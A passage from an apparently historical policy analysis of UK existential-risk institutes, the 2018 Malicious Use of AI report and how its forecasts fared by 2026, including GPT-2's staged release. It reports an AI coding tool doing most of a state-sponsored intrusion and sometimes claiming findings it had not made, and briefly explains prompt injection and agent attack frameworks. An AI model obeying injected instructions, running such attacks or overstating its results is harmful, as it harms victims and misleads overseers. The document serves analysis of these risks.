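There was also a more principled reason. The report argued that for a poorly understood risk, where nobody yet knows which specific steps would help, it is often better to build knowledge and institutions first. On that view, the third recommendation was the one that covered AI. A diplomat persuaded by the page on superintelligence would be advised to raise the subject of existential risk tactfully, since the report warned against alienating the technology researchers whose help would be essential.

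The comparison with geoengineering makes this less convincing. Geoengineering was also undeveloped, had a small research community and was not covered by any treaty, yet the authors thought diplomats should begin work on it at once. The practical difference seems to be that geoengineering had draft principles and a UN agency that was likely to take charge, so diplomats had something to discuss. The authors had nothing comparable to offer for AI. But their argument for starting early applies especially well to AI. Even a narrow ban on one type of laser took 12 years, and the survey they cited suggested an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, so 2017 was not too soon for a foreign ministry to start thinking about what a treaty on AI might contain.

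### The launch and what followed in Finland

The authors launched the report at the Finnish embassy in London on 3 February 2017 (*World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, 2017). By then, AI was almost absent from the way the report was presented. The University of Oxford's press release named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war among the most pressing existential risks and did not mention AI. John Halstead, one of the authors, also left AI out when he gave a student newspaper a list of the risks they had surveyed, which ranged from climate change to asteroids. Journalists usually repeat what a press release emphasises, so a reader of the coverage could easily have concluded that Oxford's researchers were not especially worried about AI.

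Sebastian Farquhar, the lead author, said that the team intended to work further with the Finnish government and others to implement all three recommendations, according to Cherwell's *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017). In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute said that the researchers had travelled to Helsinki, discussed existential risk with several government agencies and attended meetings at the Office of the President.

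No known Finnish law, budget or diplomatic initiative from the following years can be traced to the report, nor can any known UN decision. Finland was also interested in the long term before the project began. Its parliament already had a committee for the future, which the report held up as an example. The ministry may have used the report without leaving a public record, for instance in training or in briefings for negotiators. The public evidence shows that the Finnish government paid for the advice and listened to it, but not that it changed its policies as a result.

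### The Commons inquiry on robotics and AI

The same researchers gave AI much more prominence in their advice to legislators. In April and May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave written and oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its inquiry into robotics and AI. The written submission came from the Global Priorities Project. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October, recommended that the government establish a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the committee referred to Cotton-Barratt's oral evidence and cited the written submission as part of that recommendation.

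This was a better result than Walport's paragraph about Pandora's box. A committee of MPs had asked for a specific new body to deal with AI and had cited the researchers. A standing commission would also have partly addressed the main weakness of horizon scanning, because its members would have had to keep returning to the subject and advising ministers on it. But the citation shows only that the committee found the evidence useful. Select committees hear from many witnesses, and this one might have recommended a commission without hearing from Oxford.

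The institute also reported that the government had announced in January 2017 that it intended to create the commission. This turned out to be too hopeful, since ministers never set up a body of that name. In the budget of November 2017 they announced something related, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which went on to advise mainly on present uses of data and algorithms. It could have reached the government by several routes, and the committee's recommendation was at most one of them. (A committee of the House of Lords began its own inquiry into AI in 2017, and researchers from Oxford and Cambridge would submit evidence to that one too.)

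FHI's other contacts that year suggest why AI did so much better in parliaments than in the Finnish project. Niel Bowerman gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Miles Brundage met officials at the European Commission, and the institute answered a White House request for information on AI. In at least two cases, the Commons inquiry and the White House request, politicians or officials had already chosen AI as the subject, so the researchers did not have to persuade anyone that it deserved attention. The Finnish project had started from existential risk as a whole, so AI had to compete with nuclear war and pandemics, and the people involved already knew how to respond to a pandemic.

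### The parliamentary group for future generations

CSER's team helped to create the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. The University of Cambridge lists the group among the centre's effects on British policy, and says the centre's work also inspired a campaign for a Future Generations Bill. Both claims come from a page where the university describes the benefits of its own research, so they are probably as favourable as the facts allow.

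The idea behind the group was similar to one in the Finnish report. Future generations have no vote, so someone in politics could speak for them. The Global Priorities Project had found several models, including a commissioner in Wales and a minister in Sweden, but little evidence about whether any worked. It feared that other politicians would ignore a representative who had no power or, worse, that departments might stop thinking about the future once it was officially someone else's responsibility. It also feared that a representative might spend most of their time on pollution or cultural heritage, which already had plenty of defenders.

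The first of these worries applies fully to an all-party group, which cannot make a minister answer a letter. The second hardly applies, because no department would think such a group had taken over its duties. The third depended on what the members chose to discuss. Concern for future generations is easy to support in any party, and it did not commit politicians to anything specific on AI. It gave researchers a way to meet politicians who would not have come to a meeting about superintelligence.

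## 2018: the malicious use report and its forecasts

The report for Finland's diplomats had no recommendation on AI. Sixteen days after its launch, some people from the same circle met in Oxford to discuss the danger of people using AI to harm others, which governments already had police forces and security agencies to handle.

Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired the workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", on 19 and 20 February 2017. The list of 36 participants includes Toby Ord, Jaan Tallinn, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups discussed possible attacks and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and achievable.

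The resulting report, Brundage, Avin and colleagues' *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), appeared on 21 February 2018. It is about 100 pages long and has 26 authors from 14 institutions, including FHI, CSER, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank). Sixteen of the authors had attended the workshop. Sebastian Farquhar and Haydn Belfield had also written the Finnish report. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, later helped found the AI company Anthropic. Hackers went on to use Anthropic's software in much the way the report had predicted.

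### From loss of control to misuse

The 2018 report deals with thieves, terrorists, repressive governments and others who use AI as a tool for harm, whereas Bostrom's argument about superintelligence concerned a machine whose own goals leave out human welfare. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition covers a state that spies on its own citizens.

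The report considered only technologies that researchers had at least demonstrated or that were plausible within five years, and only cases in which somebody deliberately used an AI system, or broke into one, to undermine someone else's security. This excluded accidents, mass unemployment, developers who neglect safety because they are racing each other, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast. The report called such threats "real, important, and urgent" and left them for others to study.

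The report discusses superintelligence only briefly. The authors mention a survey in which most AI researchers thought that within fifty years machines would more likely than not outperform humans at every task surveyed. In the conclusion, they imagine very capable systems with a "just add your own goals" property, whose danger would depend on who gave them orders.

The narrower subject suited officials, because a cybersecurity agency could use the analysis without deciding whether human extinction was a serious possibility. Journalists noticed the change too. In *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, Vanian (2018) told readers of Fortune that the authors had practical concerns and were not worried about robots taking over the world. But people could mistake the choice of subject for a judgment about the risks the report left out. Malik (2018), in his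 Observer column *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence*, took the list of threats to suggest that AI was no existential danger, only a worse form of familiar problems. Brundage and colleagues had set aside the question of existential danger.

### What makes AI useful to an attacker

The analysis starts from some general properties of AI. It is dual-use, meaning the same system can help or harm. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful to both the software's owner and an attacker. AI systems are also often efficient, meaning a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. And they are often scalable, meaning more computing power or more copies let the system do the task many more times. A facial recognition system, for instance, can monitor thousands of cameras without thousands of guards.

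AI can also exceed human ability, as it had at chess and Go. It can put distance between an attacker and a victim, so the attacker is harder to identify and does not have to watch what happens. It spreads quickly, because researchers publish their methods and others often reproduce them within weeks. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves, by corrupting the data a system learns from or by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the system misreads it.

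From these properties Brundage and colleagues derived three effects, which they expected unless defences improved enough to prevent them.

The report predicted that AI would make existing threats grow. Its main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a particular person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled work, which limits how many people a fraudster can target. If an attack costs £500 in labour and succeeds one time in ten, it is worth attempting only against people who would lose more than £5,000. If software cuts the cost to 50p, it is worth attempting against anyone who would lose more than £5. Cheaper attacks therefore mean more attackers, more attacks per attacker and many more people worth attacking.

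The authors also thought that distance would make some people more willing to attack. Their evidence was that military drone operators often suffer post-traumatic stress, because they still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger. This is odd support for the claim, because it shows that killing from thousands of miles away still troubles people and leaves open whether someone who didn't have to watch would be more willing to kill.

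AI would also create new threats because it can do things no attacker could do by hand, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a large swarm. Defenders who adopted AI would take on its weaknesses too. If one server controls a fleet of robots, a successful attack on it could make them all fail at once.

The report also predicted that the typical character of attacks would change. Criminals have usually had to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and a convincing one to a few. With AI, they could send convincing messages to a million. The report therefore expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and to exploit the weaknesses of AI systems more often.

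The report then covers three domains in about six pages each. Digital security concerns attacks on computer systems and data. This part draws on experiments by security researchers, who had built a system that wrote personalised tweets and got many people to click on a link. It also describes a 2016 contest between automated hacking programs, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The winning program then did badly against human experts. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, especially with drones, which Islamic State was already using to drop explosives. Political security means a society's ability to discuss public affairs freely and truthfully and to carry out legitimate policies. The threats discussed are cheap mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake videos of politicians, which would also let a politician caught on a real video claim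 that it was fake.

### A ransomware epidemic, as imagined in 2018

Several short pieces of fiction illustrate the domains. One concerns ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

In this scenario, researchers improve the automated tools that look for software flaws, and large companies and some Western governments use them to make their systems safer. A year or two later, organised criminals adopt the same methods to find new flaws for a piece of ransomware to exploit. The report calls it WannaLaugh, evidently after WannaCry, which had spread round the world in May 2017. Up-to-date computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household gadgets are vulnerable because many no longer get updates. WannaLaugh infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Even 20 million payments would come to €6 billion.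 The software industry finally stops the epidemic by releasing countermeasures that attack the infected machines, but these wreck millions more devices and cause heating and lighting failures around the world.

In this scenario, dual-use tools spread to criminals after a short delay and make a familiar crime cheap enough to commit on an enormous scale. None of this requires a superhuman machine. Probably the most useful idea in the scenario is that the victims are not the people whose defences improved, so a government could look at the improving security of its own networks and wrongly conclude that everything was going well. The numbers are invented, and the authors gave no estimate of how likely such an epidemic was.

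### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Brundage and colleagues also asked what would happen once attackers and defenders were both using AI widely but still needed people, a stage they expected to be more than five years away. They did not settle the question, and acknowledged that the 26 authors disagreed about a good deal.

Defenders also benefit from lower costs and greater scale. A company can search its own software for flaws before releasing it. A large email provider can learn from the spam sent to all its customers and improve a single filter that protects them all. The authors thought a defence would probably succeed if it was easy to see, needed little coordination and suited the interests of those who had to pay for it.

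Many defences don't meet those conditions. The firm that makes an insecure gadget usually loses nothing when criminals use it to attack someone else, so the firm has little reason to spend money on security. Governments and large companies would protect themselves first, which is why the authors thought the largest disasters, such as an attack on a site holding weapons of mass destruction, were also the least likely. Small businesses, poor countries and ordinary people would depend on whatever protection was built into the products they bought.

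The balance between attack and defence could also differ between domains. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices, but a net or a laser that stops drones protects only one building. The authors expected a long period in which physical attacks would be easier than physical defence, and thought it would be even harder to protect people from manipulation. They expected any balance to be short-lived because technology and policy would keep changing. This is sensible but nearly impossible to test, since almost any sequence of events would fit it.

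In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, published by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still described it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, thought attackers would probably benefit more in the short term because nobody could yet rely on AI systems to defend a network by themselves.

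### How the forecasts turned out

Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so it would be unfair to fault them because the WannaLaugh scenario has not happened. But they also said plainly how they expected AI to affect security in general, and those claims can be checked against events.

The report and its press release covered different periods. The report considered technology plausible within five years, to February 2023. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, forecast growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over "the next decade", to February 2028, and quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh on the next five to ten years.

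| Forecast of 2018 | By early 2023 | By December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital: fraudsters use AI to impersonate people and write tailored messages | A few frauds with cloned voices | A video-call fraud of about $25 million in 2024, and regular use of AI by criminals | Began on time, grew later |
| Digital: AI carries out much of the hacking | No well-documented case | A spying campaign in 2025 and a marked rise in attacks using AI agents in 2026 | Came true late |
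| Digital: attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems | Mostly laboratory demonstrations | Hidden instructions in text that an AI assistant reads | Came true in another form |
| Physical: terrorists and other small groups use autonomous drones or robots | Drones with explosives, under human control | Armies use partly autonomous drones; no well-documented terrorist attack of this kind | Came true in another form |
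| Physical: hackers crash fleets of driverless cars | No known case | No known case | Has not come true |
| Political: states automate surveillance to suppress dissent | In use in Xinjiang from the start | Still in use | Already true in 2018 |
| Political: fake videos and automated propaganda manipulate opinion on a vast scale | Crude fakes with little effect | Good fakes are common; little evidence of a vast effect | Tools arrived, predicted effect has not |

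### AI agents and the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They thought one would come soon, and cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected one within a year.

Impersonation was the first of the forecast misuses to occur. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to fraudsters after a phone call in what sounded like his boss's voice. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were fake. The 2018 report had suggested that a chatbot might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". This was a good forecast, although people rather than a chatbot ran the Arup fraud.

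AI took much longer to do the hacking itself. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The AI sometimes claimed to have found things it had not.

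A year later this was no longer exceptional. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Martin described attackers combining cheap AI models with frameworks that direct an agent through an attack. Security teams had built these frameworks for red teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

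On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had been targeting organisations in government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, added that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. (The FBI called the campaigns "SI-enabled" because an executive order tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI.) Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reported that the bureau wanted organisations to contain such attacks automatically and to have a person approve payments.

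These attacks came more than three years after the five-year deadline, but within the decade. They closely match the first effect described in the 2018 report, the growth of existing threats. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that agents now worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failure at once and cost little to run. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) made the general judgment, in wording close to the 2018 report's, that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors wanted but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

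The forecast about the character of attacks was less accurate. Brundage and colleagues expected finely targeted attacks that would evade detection. The agents of 2026 tried everything and were so noisy that defenders could easily spot them, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. The FBI named no culprits, which would fit the forecast that attacks would be hard to trace, but investigators often have other reasons to withhold names.

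Artex also supports the report's claim that it would be hard to stop AI tools from spreading. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Hacker News, the tool came out in July as free software and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, on 8 October. By 24 November, 8,427 Artex control panels had been counted on the open internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, so this is not a count of attackers, but it does show that the original was removed far too late to contain the tool.

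Nobody has published a good measure of how much harm all this has done. The FBI did not say how many incidents there were, and ThreatRoundup noted that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. Official assessments also changed from week to week. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, experts had seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks, and a post at the start of December was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

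The large number of repairs resembles the hopeful opening of the WannaLaugh story, and the NCSC's advice addresses the gloomy part. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is reassuring for organisations that follow good practice, but the 2018 report was concerned about those that don't.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting training data and altering stop signs to confuse driverless cars. It did not describe prompt injection, the attack of this kind that has caused the most concern since 2022. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI assistant obeys them as if they came from its user. The attack depends on assistants that read text and act on it, which hardly existed in 2018.

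### Drones, surveillance and fake videos

In the physical domain, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was right about how the technology would develop and mostly wrong about who would use it. It had pointed out that self-steering is useful when jamming cuts a drone off from its operator. In the war in Ukraine, both sides developed drones that could steer themselves through jamming for the last part of a flight. United Nations experts had already reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had deployed drones able to attack without a link to an operator, though it was unclear whether any had done so.

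But Brundage and colleagues thought some of the most worrying attacks might come from small groups and individuals. In August 2018, less than six months after they published, two drones carrying explosives and flown by people blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech in Caracas. No terrorist attack with an autonomous swarm, or with a machine that uses facial recognition to find its victim, seems to have been publicly documented since. Nor has anyone used hacked cars in the way Brundage and colleagues feared. An attack by AI agents on power or water supplies would connect the digital and physical domains, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

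Of the report's political forecasts, automated surveillance was largely happening already. In one scenario, the police arrest a man because a computer has flagged his online rants and his purchases for a protest. Five days after the report came out, Human Rights Watch described a system in Xinjiang, in western China, that combined data from cameras and checkpoints and picked out people for the police to investigate.

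Fake videos of leaders did appear, as the report forecast. In March 2022 one appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and fooled few people. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used a convincing clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in a primary. But there is no evidence of the manipulation "on previously unimaginable scales" forecast in Cambridge's press release. The International AI Safety Report found that in experiments AI could change people's beliefs about as well as human writers could, but that manipulators were not yet using it widely. Manipulation on that scale would be hard to measure, so the forecast may be more accurate than it looks.

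*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the most common harm from fake video only briefly. It noted that people had begun putting other people's faces into pornography, and treated this as an early sign that the public would stop trusting video. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornography made without the consent of the women in them.

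### The critics of 2018

Malik criticised the most vivid scenario, in which a cleaning robot joins the other robots at a ministry in Berlin, recognises the finance minister and explodes. He argued that if guards let a bomb into the building, a person could have carried it, so the problem was poor security and not AI. He added that the authorities had spent two decades worrying about terrorists with advanced technology while terrorists drove cars into crowds. The record supports him; in New Orleans in January 2025, for example, a supporter of Islamic State killed 14 people with a pickup truck. Vice had also thought that swarms of tiny autonomous drones seemed far off, and they still seem far off now.

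Malik was partly right about fake videos too. He argued that Photoshop had made people sceptical of photographs, and that false stories spread because people want to believe them. His argument fits the Zelensky video, which had little effect, but it doesn't apply to fraud, since an employee who joins a video meeting with familiar colleagues has no reason to be sceptical. He wrote almost nothing in his column about hacking, the subject on which the report's forecasts came closest to being right.

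The blog post *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) made a more basic complaint. It argued that risk is the product of probability and impact, but that the report kept calling things "plausible" and hardly went further. Without some measure of risk, nobody can decide what to deal with first.

This was the best criticism at the time, and it has held up. The report treated hacking, killer robots and propaganda at equal length. Someone using it to divide a budget in 2018 could not have learned from it that hacking would become an urgent problem within nine years, while killer robots would remain mostly a matter for armies. The lack of data was a real obstacle, and precise percentages might only have misled people, as the 0.1% chance of extinction had two years earlier. The closest the report came to a probability was the Black Hat survey, whose respondents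 expected attacks much too soon if they had in mind the kind that came in 2025.

The authors could still have ranked the threats and given their reasons, as Farquhar had helped to do in 2016 for global catastrophes. Their own analysis noted that software spreads faster than hardware, that many attackers already had the skills and the motive to try AI in cyberattacks, and that robotics was progressing more slowly than other parts of the field. These were reasons to rank the digital domain first. Instead, the authors made four general recommendations about research and cooperation, which apply to all three domains.

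## 2018 and 2019: what the malicious use report asked for and who responded

The first two of the four recommendations in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a worry raised at the Oxford workshop. Politicians who did not understand AI might write bad laws about it. Researchers might avoid discussing misuse with them, for fear of giving the field a bad name, losing funding or bringing on regulation too early, and the politicians would then understand even less.

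*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four recommendations. It asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse, and to avoid measures that hold back research unless the benefits justify them. Researchers and engineers were asked to remember that their work is dual-use when they choose projects, and to contact the right people when they can foresee a harmful application. The other two recommendations asked everyone who works on AI or AI policy to borrow good practice from fields with more experience of dangerous knowledge, especially computer security, and to bring more groups into the discussion, from national security experts to the general public.

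None of the recommendations names a ministry, a budget or a date. An official could have complied with the first by arranging a few meetings. The authors said their work was exploratory and they did not want to make very specific proposals "that may not be viable". Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made the report sound more demanding, telling readers that it called for governments and corporations worldwide to address the danger.

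The authors then listed four areas for further research, mostly as questions.

| Research area | Some of the questions | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from computer security | Can developers prove mathematically that an AI system has certain properties? Could chips prevent copying or make it easier to audit their use? | AI developers, security researchers, chip makers |
| Openness | Should somebody assess the risks of certain results before publication? | Researchers and their employers |
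| A culture of responsibility | How should universities teach ethics to AI researchers? Would protection for whistleblowers help? | Universities and employers |
| Technology and policy | Is it feasible to monitor hardware, data or talent? Should the legal definition of hacking cover tricking an AI system? | Developers, legislators and regulators |

Most of the recommended work falls to researchers and companies. The authors had in mind the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the risks of moving genes between organisms. Paul Berg, a leading scientist in the field, played a key part in the conference, which promoted a moratorium on some experiments and led to research on containment and a framework for regulation. It was reasonable to hope for something similar in 2018, because AI researchers understood the technology far better than officials did and decided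 for themselves what to publish. The drawback of relying on researchers and companies was that a government could ignore the report without visibly refusing anything.

### Should researchers publish everything?

AI researchers in 2018 published a great deal, often including their code. The report's most disputed idea was that researchers might sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons.

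The model was the way computer security experts disclose flaws. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a web browser tells the browser's maker, and publishes the details only after the company has sent users a fix. Criminals can then use the details only against people who have not installed the fix.

This works because somebody can fix the flaw, and the secrecy can end once they do. It should work for many flaws in AI systems, and the malicious use report suggested exploring confidential ways to disclose them. It works much less well for a new capability. If a laboratory builds a program that writes convincing lies, there is no manufacturer to warn and no fix to install. Withholding the program for a while may give other people time to prepare, but it is hard to tell when they have prepared enough.

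Brundage and colleagues suggested several options for such cases. Researchers could assess the risks before publishing in especially sensitive areas, such as methods of attacking AI systems. They could share some results only with organisations that had good security and suitable ethical standards. A company could also keep an AI system on its own computers and let customers use it there, which the report called central access. Many people could then benefit from the system without getting a copy they could misuse. The authors wondered how long this would last, since cheaper computing would let more people build their own systems.

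The case for publishing openly is strong too. Researchers build on one another's published work, and companies turn it into useful products. Openness can also help defenders, who struggle to prepare for a method of attack they have never seen.

The authors accepted that openness has benefits and did not propose a rule. They asked whether risk assessments before publication would be premature, and doubted that limits on sharing code could fully succeed, because a determined and well-funded attacker could steal it. In a footnote they also warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial. They thought anyone who adopted a practice such as responsible disclosure should explain why publicly, so that others could judge the reasons.

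### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

A year later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI was concerned that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk, and called the limited release an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

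Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had co-written the malicious use report. Two of its other authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, had commented on a draft. The GPT-2 decision is the clearest case of anyone trying out the report's ideas about openness, but because of this overlap it is poor evidence that the report persuaded anyone. OpenAI itself linked the decision to its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published.

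Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written by a former OpenAI intern, discussed this accusation but described the model as undoubtedly a big advance. In late 2016 the same writer had searched through the output of an earlier kind of system for a single plausible sentence, whereas GPT-2 had produced a whole story about unicorns that spoke English.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was named on the cover of the 2018 report, but it thought OpenAI's release strategy "could have been much better" and saw risks in hinting at dangers without backing them up. It left open whether withholding the model was right. The complaint was fair, and close to the report's own footnote. OpenAI had given its reasons publicly, but outsiders could not test the full model and had to trust OpenAI about much of the danger.

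Others argued about whether OpenAI should release the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) quoted the report's recommendations and agreed that judging such risks takes people from many fields. It then set out a case for release, which its author felt had received too little thought, but did not claim to know the right answer. In the online magazine The Gradient, one article (*OpenAI*) asked OpenAI to publish the model, and another (*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*) defended the company. The second article responded to the comparison to Photoshop, which Malik had also made, by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

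OpenAI released three larger versions over the following nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from all three.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

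Researchers did learn something from the delay. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the largest model, but warned that this was too low to rely on alone. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written.

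Withholding the model did not stop others from building it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. But several groups, including the software company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, held back their own largest models. Their restraint is better evidence of influence than OpenAI's own decision, because they had not written the policy and could have ignored it.

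In November OpenAI released the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One reason it gave was that the full model was only slightly more credible than the August version. That is a weak test for a staged release, because a developer could reach a very convincing model through small steps without ever deciding whether the total increase is acceptable. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The nine months were probably most useful as practice for releasing later models.

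In 2026 the leading American developers usually keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, much as in the central access arrangement. They sometimes admit only approved users at first. Chinese companies publish models that are some months behind, so withholding a model still mostly just delays the spread of its capabilities. Central access also serves the developers' commercial interests, so it is hard for outsiders to apply the footnote's test of whether security is the real motive.

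### The House of Lords committee

*AI in the UK*, published by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 16 April 2018, is the best record of British legislators using the institutes' work on misuse. The Lords had appointed the committee in June 2017. It received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses between October and December.

The opening pages of the committee's report describe an ordinary day in a world full of AI, in which "you" receive an email that seems to come from your partner and asks for your bank login details. A footnote cites the malicious use report, in which 26 experts warned that AI could produce such messages on a large scale. The malicious use report can hardly have shaped the inquiry, because it appeared only in February, two months after the committee heard its last witness, and the committee ordered its own report to be printed on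 13 March.

The committee had already encountered these ideas in written evidence from FHI, which it used to explain how AI could automate spear phishing. On 16 November 2017, six of its members visited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Martina Kunz of CSER briefed them on "bad actors". They said that AI could let hackers personalise attacks on a much greater scale, and that researchers should consider more than the uses they hoped for. They also warned of an arms race between countries and were not optimistic about international restrictions.

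On the same visit, researchers from the Leverhulme Centre told the members they thought around 1% of AI research should not be published because its likely uses were too dangerous. The committee put this to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He agreed that researchers had a responsibility to avoid obvious misuse, but preferred principles and guidelines to definite rules. He gave the example of 3D printing, which can produce illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin, a security expert at Imperial College London, agreed with him, and pointed out that software companies pay people who report flaws so that the companies can fix them before the public finds out.

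The committee proposed that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI research unless applicants showed that they had thought about misuse and explained how they would prevent it. It did not recommend restrictions on publishing. The concern about misuse can be traced from a briefing in Cambridge, through a question to witnesses, to the funding recommendation. The Cambridge researchers had not asked for this measure, but they had clearly helped to put the problem on the committee's agenda.

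Checking at the funding stage lets a funder ask for changes before a dangerous result exists. But it misses private companies that pay for their own research, so the rule would not have applied to a project like GPT-2 even if OpenAI had been British. Applicants may also not know what a project will discover, and they could easily satisfy the funder with a standard paragraph.

The committee's other recommendation on misuse was for the Cabinet Office. The committee was surprised that the government's interim strategy for cybersecurity science and technology, published in December 2017, discussed the opportunities of AI in cybersecurity but none of the risks. It wanted the final version to cover both. It also wanted research on protecting the data that AI systems learn from against sabotage. The malicious use report had discussed this danger too, but the committee's evidence on it came mainly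 from businesses, including the cybersecurity company NCC Group, so the whole chapter should not be credited to Oxford and Cambridge.

(The committee also seems to have misread the Black Hat survey. It reported that 62% of those polled thought hackers were already using machine learning, rather than that they expected this within a year.)

### What the committee thought of general AI

The institutes had less success with their older concern, artificial general intelligence, which the committee defined as a machine with all the intellectual abilities of a human, and perhaps greater ones. Citing evidence from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, the committee found "little to no progress" towards such a machine. Its report used "AI" to mean narrow systems built for specific tasks, unless it stated otherwise. The committee said it had considered the prospect of superintelligent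 machines but believed that the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

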